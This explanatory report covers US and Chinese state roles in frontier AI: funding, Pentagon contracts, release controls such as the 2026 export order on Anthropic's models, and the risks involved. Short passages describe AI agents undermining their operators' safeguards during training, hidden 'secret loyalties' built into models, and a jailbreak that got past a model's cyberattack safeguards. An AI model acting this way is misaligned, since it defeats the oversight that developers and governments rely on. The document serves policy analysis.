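# Government and military roles in frontier AI: how the US and Chinese states affect the risk

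## What state involvement means, and what it is compared with

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains them. Most are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI on the American side and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai on the Chinese side. State involvement means any action by which a government changes which frontier models exist, who can get them or what people use them for. The American and Chinese governments both do a good deal of this, including through their armed forces. People disagree about whether state involvement makes AI more or less dangerous than leaving the work to private laboratories, partly because they are often comparing different things.

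Companies build most frontier AI because it costs so much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, for data, specialised staff and computing power. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry accounts for over 90% of notable AI models, and the computing power behind such models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, a rate that amounts to roughly 36-fold over three years. Companies can raise money for this growth because they expect to sell access to their models, an option few universities or ministries have.

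Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones. Quartz, summarising the same index, gives 50 and 30. The ratio is about 1.7 to 1 in both cases, so it is safer to rely on than either pair of numbers.

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, the model weights, until the outputs are good enough. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. A laboratory can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, or publish it as an open-weight model, after which nobody can recall it. Frontier models cost a lot to make and very little to copy, so a government concerned about who has them must consider theft and publication as well as sales.

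### Four roles for a state

A government acts as funder and buyer when it pays for research, data centres or finished products, and this changes what is worth building. Quartz reports that Chinese government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds, have invested an estimated $184 billion in Chinese AI firms since 2000.

The state acts as a controller of releases when it delays, limits or stops access to a model, by law or by informal pressure. For instance, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register the model with the country's internet regulator. The US export order of June 2026 is another example.

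A government is a military user when its armed forces use a model, for example to sort intelligence reports or plan an operation. One contract can make a government both a buyer and a military user. Its spending affects what laboratories build, and its military use determines what a wrong answer can lead to. The US military's use of Anthropic's model Claude became widely known through a dispute over whether the military or Anthropic sets the limits on that use.

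The state acts as an owner when it holds part or all of a company or programme. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, which makes chips rather than frontier models. The most extreme form is nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a whole company or its assets.

A state can have one of these roles without the others, so judging its influence by what it owns would miss most of it. The US government's stake in Intel was passive and brought no board seat, so it gave the government little control. Under China's registration rule, the regulator doesn't need to own any of a company to decide whether it can offer its chatbot to the public.

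Testing models before release is a borderline case of release control. By June 2026 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These agreements are voluntary, and the official list of duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newer name, includes no power to block a model. Informal power is harder to rule out. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check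 what a developer was expected to do if officials disliked a test result.

Open-weight models also limit the role. Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. The American centre assessed it after the release but could do little else.

### The main state bodies

On the American side:

- The Defense Department, also styled the Department of War, buys models and uses them.
- The Commerce Department administers export controls on advanced technology and houses the testing centre.
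- CAISI, now CAISSI, evaluates American and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and is part of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates federal policy on it.
- The intelligence agencies, which the Director of National Intelligence oversees, follow foreign AI programmes and help to secure American ones; the National Security Agency (NSA) has a centre for the purpose.

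On the Chinese side:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and decides which AI services may reach the public.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, sets economic plans and steers large investments.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs industrial policy and technical standards for the sector.
- The Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping, commands the armed forces.
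- The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, buys and uses AI systems.

The words "super intelligence" in the name of a US body do not indicate how capable the systems are. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order changed the terminology but not the scope of the existing law.

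In October 2026 Trump added a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, its four leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection and competition regulator), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the four is from the Commerce Department, which has the government's testing expertise.

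### Four risks

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or correct. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and they name three conditions. The system must have the capabilities to undermine oversight, it must tend to use them for that purpose, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Governments most directly influence the last condition. A state that connects a model to weapons or a power grid, with permission to act, makes any failure more dangerous, but a state can also forbid such connections.

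Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities for loss of control on this scale, but their evidence stops before December 2025. By the autumn of 2026, three US agencies had issued ten voluntary practices for a milder version of the problem, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) act without instruction during training or testing and undermine their operators' safeguards. The steps in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* include shutting down the behaviour, confirming containment before the agents resume work, and notifying the government. The NSA helped write the practices, so an intelligence agency already has an advisory role in safety work inside private laboratories.

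Misuse by outsiders means deliberate harm by people who neither built the model nor govern its use, such as criminals, terrorists or a foreign intelligence service that has stolen the weights. Bengio and colleagues cover the broader category of malicious use, from fraud and manipulation to cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

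Scale AI, a data and testing company, and CAISSI tried to measure part of this risk with a set of 600 chemistry questions they built, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models were right about half the time, that the best scored about 67%, and that they mostly answered even the questions they had flagged as dual-use. These results are evidence of weak safeguards, but they don't show that anyone could make a weapon with the answers.

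War or escalation covers armed conflict that AI makes more likely, larger or harder to stop. A commander might act on faulty AI output. A government might also attack or coerce a rival because it expects that rival to gain a decisive lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at nearly all cognitive tasks), gives a blockade of Taiwan as one way China might try to slow a centralised American programme. A blockade could have that effect because, according to Stanford HAI, almost all the computing power behind leading models depends on a single chip foundry on the island.

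Concentration of power means that a small group uses AI to gain power that courts, elections, rivals or subordinates can no longer check. The group might be in a government, a company or both, so private ownership alone does not protect against this risk. The risk includes misuse of a model by the people in charge of it, but not misuse by outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no chapter on concentration of power or on war. The reasons to worry about either are based more on argument and historical comparison than on measurement.

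### Riskier than what?

"State-run AI is riskier than private AI" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them may say very little about the others.

The state might replace the laboratories by absorbing them into a single programme or shutting them out of frontier work. The comparison is then between one project and several. Forethought examines this comparison for Western countries and concludes that the overall effect is very unclear, but tentatively guesses that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power.

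Or the state might direct the laboratories, which stay private but train, release or sell models on conditions that officials set. The effect on risk then depends heavily on the officials. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets and a small fraction of the cost of one leading model. According to Associated Press reporting in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, the centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, his replacement resigned after some months, and there has been no permanent head since. Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics will now influence the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. Supervised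 laboratories are probably safer than unsupervised ones in general, but it remains unclear whether supervision by a body in this condition makes much difference.

The third possibility is that the state adds a programme of its own, such as a secret military model, while the companies carry on. All the risks from the private laboratories remain, and the state's programme adds another developer that might cut corners and another set of weights to guard. It also gives the government staff who understand the technology at first hand and makes it less dependent on its suppliers.

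"Private" also needs defining. Forethought prefers several laboratories to one, but it means laboratories under regulation that tempers the race between them, possibly with government help on security. A single project would look considerably better if the alternative were unregulated laboratories. Some of the disagreement about centralising AI is about how well governments would regulate it if they did not centralise it.

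The answer can also differ by country. American laboratories can refuse a contract, sue the government or complain to Congress, and a state takeover would remove those independent centres of power. Chinese companies already need permission from a state whose ruling party also commands the army. State ownership would probably remove less independence from them because they have less to lose, though it might still change how fast they work or how well they guard their models.

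A single measure can reduce one risk and increase another. If the US government merged US laboratories into one guarded programme, thieves would have fewer security systems to probe and the state would give the programme its best protection, so the weights should be harder to steal and misuse by outsiders less likely. But the merger would also remove the rival laboratories, whose staff have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would end the commercial pressure to sell the best models widely, and it would tie the one remaining developer closely to one president. Forethought also worries that, with fewer independent experts looking, it would be easier to build a secret loyalty into a model, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or faction.

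Neither effect is certain. A single programme would be a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services might attack it earlier and harder, and a very large one would have more staff and buildings to protect. However, its designers could limit its power by letting many companies sell access to its models, or by forbidding it to lobby and buy media companies. Forethought argues that the people in charge could reverse such limits, whereas competitors constrain each other whether or not anyone in government wants them to.

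The prediction that a merger would concentrate power is firmer than the prediction that it would improve security. Merging laboratories in itself removes rivals, but much of the gain in security comes from money and expertise, which the government could also supply to, or demand from, laboratories that remained separate.

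## Public money: what the two states pay for and what it buys them

A government can put money into frontier AI through research grants, purchases, infrastructure support and investment funds. Each gives the government a different amount of influence over what a laboratory builds.

Research grants strongly influence what universities work on, because the funder picks the question, but frontier laboratories get their money from sales and investment and barely need grants. When a government buys a laboratory's product, it can ask for changes, and the laboratory has reason to listen if the government is a large customer or if other customers want the same thing.

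Infrastructure support means land, electricity, computing power or cheap loans. It lets a laboratory train bigger models sooner, but the laboratory still decides what to train unless the government attaches conditions. A state investment fund buys shares in companies and can decide which young ones survive. If it has a board seat or the right to demand its money back, it can also press a company to change strategy. Chinese governments use such funds far more than Washington does, though the US has begun to take stakes in companies such as Intel.

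### The Pentagon as a customer

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which brings AI into the armed forces, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to CDAO (2025), each contract pays for work with AI agents and has a ceiling of $200 million, though the government could pay much less. The office called its approach "commercial-first", meaning that it adapts what companies already sell, so the models it gets are mostly those already on the market.

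The contracts stayed secret until The Intercept, a news organisation, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a much closer relationship than a sale of software. All four agreements provide for the company and the military to share information with each other. The records also cover briefings, risk forecasts and tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined crisis. An amendment of 27 February 2026 lets OpenAI's engineers work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that these engineers have security clearances and that cleared safety researchers are also involved.

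The records have large gaps. The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amendment. The released xAI and Google documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may contain oversight terms.

A disputed clause in one version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract requires the company to deliver "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, so the clause would directly affect what the company builds. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI says that this version was a draft and that it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon says that no active contract contains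 the phrase. However, a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version and then took this back. OpenAI and the government had also signed a paper on 6 February that indicates they agreed to a version with the same number.

The Pentagon almost certainly asked for such a model, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the department. It is much less clear whether the department got one. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

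### How much influence does $200 million buy?

In July 2025, Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was roughly $4 billion to $5 billion, so the $200 million ceiling on its contract equaled 4% to 5% of a year's revenue. OpenAI's contract ran for two years. If Anthropic's did too, it could bring in at most $100 million a year, or 2% to 2.5%. In May 2026, Anthropic stated a run rate of over $47 billion. The same ceiling then equaled about 0.4% of a year's revenue, or about 0.2% if spread over two years. Both shares were about a tenth of what they had been ten months earlier.

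Such a small customer seems to have little influence through its payments. Losing the contract would barely affect Anthropic's finances, and in early 2026 the company let a larger deal collapse over limits it wanted on military use.

The US government can also threaten a company's revenue from other customers. After the talks failed, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars its products from defence systems and contracts. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes the bar as also covering business with the government's contractors. Many large companies do some work for the US government. If, for illustration, companies with defence contracts provided 10% of Anthropic's revenue, the designation would have threatened $4.7 billion a year, over 20 times the ceiling of the original contract. A federal judge overturned the designation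 in late August 2026, but Anthropic could not have counted on that when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

Competition among AI companies also helps the Pentagon. OpenAI signed its own classified agreement on 27 February, and Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) lists eight companies that had reached such agreements by 1 May, on terms the Pentagon has mostly not disclosed. Anthropic was not among them. A laboratory that refuses the Pentagon's terms can expect a rival to take its place, so the Pentagon can get much of what it wants without persuading any particular company.

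However, Anthropic announced its $47 billion run rate after the designation. The Pentagon could make a refusal expensive, but apparently not ruinous, for a company growing that fast. A laboratory that relied on a few government customers would have been in a far weaker position.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest American programme that might look like a state AI project is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project in the order that created it, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order is about science, and requires the Energy Secretary to build a platform that joins federal scientific data to the national laboratories' supercomputers. He must use it to train "scientific foundation models", which are models for a field such as materials or biology. He had 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one problem.

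The order repeatedly makes the work "subject to available appropriations", because a president can announce a programme but only Congress can fund it. According to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, the department had awarded $320 million for the platform and invited applications for another $294 million, mostly out of its regular budget. Lockwood, a commentator on the programme, says the department "recolored" the $320 million as Genesis funding. A request for $1.2 billion for a new office to support the mission was still before Congress when IFP wrote, and the House had signalled that it would not agree.

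The sums grew in July 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 agencies and problems that include childhood cancer, the electricity grid, and the faster design of conventional and nuclear weapon components. According to GovConWire, a trade publication, the Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and over $1.3 billion in the next.

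Very little of this money goes to frontier laboratories. Of the 278 projects the Department of Energy selected, universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Some support also goes from frontier laboratories to the government. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the 24. By July 2026 the programme's partners had promised it more than $800 million, much of it as computing power, cloud credits and access to models (Department of Energy, 2026).

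Lockwood finds it unclear what companies gain from joining the research projects. According to IFP, members of the programme's consortium get access to the department's data, expertise and equipment. If so, the government's main influence here comes from owning scarce resources. Companies can raise money from many investors, but they can't easily buy decades of nuclear engineering records, so access to those records might draw them to scientific work they would otherwise not do. IFP also thinks the department should be selective about building its own models, because industry leads in that area and spends more on computing.

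### Federal land and electricity

The US government now offers some of its land for data centres. Trump's order of July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) also provides for loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy what a project produces. Data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand can qualify.

The same order revoked one that President Biden had signed in January. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), Biden promised to lease federal sites for frontier AI and to commit some of the capacity to small businesses and startups. According to the American Public Power Association, the leases would also have placed contractual obligations on developers, partly to promote clean energy and keep consumer prices low. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting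 of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) dismissed the old order's terms as "DEI and climate requirements". A lease is an obvious place to put conditions on developers, and these could as easily cover the security of model weights.

The Department of Energy picked four of its sites in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Progress has been uneven:

- At Paducah, Kentucky, the investment company Brookfield is to run a 1.8-gigawatt campus, with over $100 billion of private money for the whole project and completion expected in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).
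- At Savannah River, South Carolina, the government chose a company to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre, but NNSA (2026), the nuclear weapons agency in charge of the site, stresses that this is not a final award.
- At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the department is not accepting the proposals it had asked for, as Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported in August 2026.

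The US government can provide land for data centres more easily than the power to run them. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compared 31 candidate sites and found that nearly every military and Energy Department site lacked the generating capacity for a gigawatt data centre. The energy infrastructure would cost about as much as the data centre. NextEra, an energy company, plans to build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at Paducah and add batteries. The Army is offering land at nine bases under a similar arrangement, and TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* reports that developers must be able to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and maintain it for 14 days.

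The government does attach conditions, but they are about electricity. The Paducah announcement includes a pledge to protect household electricity bills but nothing about the models to be trained there.

### Chinese funds, vouchers and subsidies

A Chinese government guidance fund begins with public money, often from a province or city, and raises more from state banks, state-owned companies and private investors. Its managers buy shares in companies in industries the government wants to promote. Cities commonly expect something in return, such as a local office or factory. The funds have the most influence when a founder is deciding which industry to enter and where to set up.

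State investors also set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) in January 2025. That would pay for 16 leading models at $500 million each, but the fund covers the wider industry, so frontier laboratories are likely to receive far less than the full amount.

When a company, usually a small one, uses a computing voucher, it rents computing power from an approved data centre and the local government pays part of the bill. The company chooses what to train, but the government has some say over the hardware because it decides which data centres to approve. Local governments also subsidise rent, taxes and electricity. Some of these subsidies change which chips companies buy, even if they don't affect the companies' models. In 2025, for example, some provinces offered cheaper electricity to data centres that ran on Chinese chips and excluded those with foreign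 ones.

It's harder to find signs that money from state funds has changed the models themselves. Z.ai took investment from funds backed by several Chinese cities, while DeepSeek grew on money from its founder's hedge fund. Both published open-weight language models that compete with American ones. These are only two companies, and both answer to the same regulators, but their models would probably differ more visibly if state shareholders had a strong effect on them.

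### Comparing the two countries

According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 4 Economy* (2026) warns that the Chinese figure probably understates the country's spending because it leaves out government guidance funds. The estimate of $184 billion for those funds covers 2000 to 2023, so it can't be added to one year's private investment. A rough US counterpart is the $20.4 billion that public bodies spent on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 8 Policy and Governance* (2026).

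| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Public money counted | $20.4 billion in contracts and grants, 2013–2024 | $184 billion from guidance funds, 2000–2023 |
| Average public money per year | $1.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| That average as a share of private investment in 2025 | 0.6% | 62% |

The last two rows are crude figures calculated by simple division. Spending was probably much higher in the later years than in the early ones, and a fund's purchase of shares is different from a grant. But these problems are too small to explain the hundredfold difference in the last row, so public money matters far more to the Chinese industry than to the American one.

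Chinese state funds don't close the gap with the US in total AI investment. In 2025 alone, American private investment in AI exceeded Chinese private investment by $273.5 billion, which is more than China's guidance funds are thought to have put into AI in 24 years.

The private figures also include only what investors put into companies, so they miss what Alibaba, Google or Microsoft spends on data centres out of its own revenue. Stanford HAI's count of large AI computing clusters that are wholly or partly public (85 in China, 41 in North America) captures some of what the investment figures miss. But it gives a small cluster the same weight as a huge one, and private owners hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing power.

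### When money steers and when it only speeds things up

Public money steers a laboratory when it comes with a condition that changes the product and the laboratory can't easily replace the money. If there is no such condition, the money mostly lets the laboratory do what it already planned to do, but sooner. A laboratory with plenty of other funding can refuse the condition, as Anthropic did.

By this test, most American support for frontier AI only speeds it up, and perhaps not by much. If Brookfield would have built a similar campus on private land, the Paducah deal changes little besides the location. If the federal site saves years of permitting and grid work, larger models will arrive earlier, but nothing in the deal speeds up safety research or security to match. The government could change that by attaching conditions to the lease, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs.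 After construction, it would have to rely on regulation.

Public money gives the Chinese state more influence over companies than it gives the US government because private capital is scarcer in China. That influence is greatest over young companies with few other investors, and the clearest examples concern chips and locations. A successful laboratory with paying customers or a rich parent company can do without a city's fund, though it still needs the state's permission to offer its model to the public.

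The "minimal refusal rates" clause is the only case here of a state using a contract to ask for a change in how a model behaves, and it matters more for safety than its price would suggest. A data centre costs billions but doesn't determine how the models running in it behave. Adjusting how often a finished model refuses costs far less, so a fairly small contract could pay for it, and an army would then have a model with fewer safeguards.

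## How the US government came to control model releases

A government can control the release of a model through a statutory licence, an emergency order or an informal request.

Under a statutory licensing system, a law sets out which models need approval, who gives it and on what grounds, and usually lets a company appeal against a refusal. The US approves new medicines in roughly this way. Under an emergency order, an official uses a broad existing power, often one that legislators wrote for another purpose, and the company must obey at once. An informal request has no legal force, but a company may comply because it shares the concern or because it expects something worse if it refuses.

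The US had no licensing law for frontier models in 2026. In less than four weeks that June, President Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, his Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order to Anthropic, and White House officials made an informal request to OpenAI.

### The voluntary scheme of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a scheme through which developers could show the government their most capable models early. The scheme applies to "covered frontier models". To identify them, the agencies must build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and choose a threshold. The director of the NSA then decides which models exceed it, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director. The order doesn't define covered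 models by size, cost or a list of abilities. Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, since they can't determine this on their own.

A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public could wait longer because the trusted partners come first, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, but the administration shortened this after companies objected that it would slow them down, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

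Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That wording covers only the scheme and doesn't limit the Commerce Department's powers under export law, which the department used ten days later.

A voluntary scheme also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would give attackers a reason to target those systems.

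### The emergency order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting it to get past its safeguards, and the government learned of the report.

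At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" anywhere access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. The legal reasoning went roughly as follows:

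1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain civilian technology abroad. The department normally publishes a list of controlled items. Frontier models were not on it, because the Trump administration had abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have added model weights.
2. An "is-informed" letter lets the department go around the list. Officials privately inform one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence.
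3. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the US counts as exporting it to that person's country. If a Canadian engineer reads controlled source code in Seattle, the law treats the code as sent to Canada.
4. Lutnick treated use of the models as a release of them. Anthropic would therefore need a licence to answer a foreign user's question, even if the user and the computers were both in California.

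Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but it calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not mention.

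The fourth step is the weakest legally. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that under the department's rules, "potential access" to a technology is not a release. The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce could reply that a rival can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. But the deemed export rule exempts compiled software, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

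Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for cutting off every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never settle these questions.

### What ended the order

Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all of which it considers less capable than Fable 5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating an attack,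 and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had a strong interest in getting this result, but it named the models, so others with the report could repeat the test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The tests are good evidence that this particular jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, but much weaker evidence about whether someone would soon find a worse one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

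Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration says Anthropic failed to take the concerns seriously. It also describes a second letter from Lutnick, dated 26 June, which let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed off. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

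He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

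Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to Lutnick's final letter, as reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick reserved the power to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The promise about future models probably matters more than the new classifier, because it gives officials a say in releases that the original order did not cover.

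### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

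OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent the government names of customers and the government gave feedback. The company called this a "short-term step" and said it should not become the "long-term default". According to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, the White House then cleared a general launch, which took place on 9 July.

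General access therefore came 13 days after the preview. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing anyway, so the request may have delayed the release by less than 13 days.

It's hard to say how voluntary this was. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic order and may have shared their concern, but it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. That gives companies good reason to treat the voluntary scheme as compulsory.

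### What officials said about evidence and procedure

Kessler's testimony is the fullest public account of how the government reached its decision on Anthropic. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter, even one that imposes a worldwide licence requirement.

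Committee members also asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from an evaluation of the risks. When they asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have reached that view only after the order, or strong safeguards may still have seemed inadequate for a model with these abilities. The government has not published an assessment that would show which explanation is right.

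Four members of the House, two from each party, had already sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for new controls on emerging technology. They also asked whether other available models had the same capability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who decides when to restore access. A published rule would have settled most of these questions in advance.

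### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The scheme Trump ordered in June did not make the process much clearer to outsiders, because the White House had still not published the framework in September. The administration's next steps relied mostly on promises.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding". A company that broke them would risk embarrassment and might receive another letter from the Commerce Department.

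Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its chair. Clayton said the group had set out a path for implementing the accord. RedState, a partisan conservative outlet, reported in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that the group adopted a charter at its first meeting, in mid-October, and asked the president's science council to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

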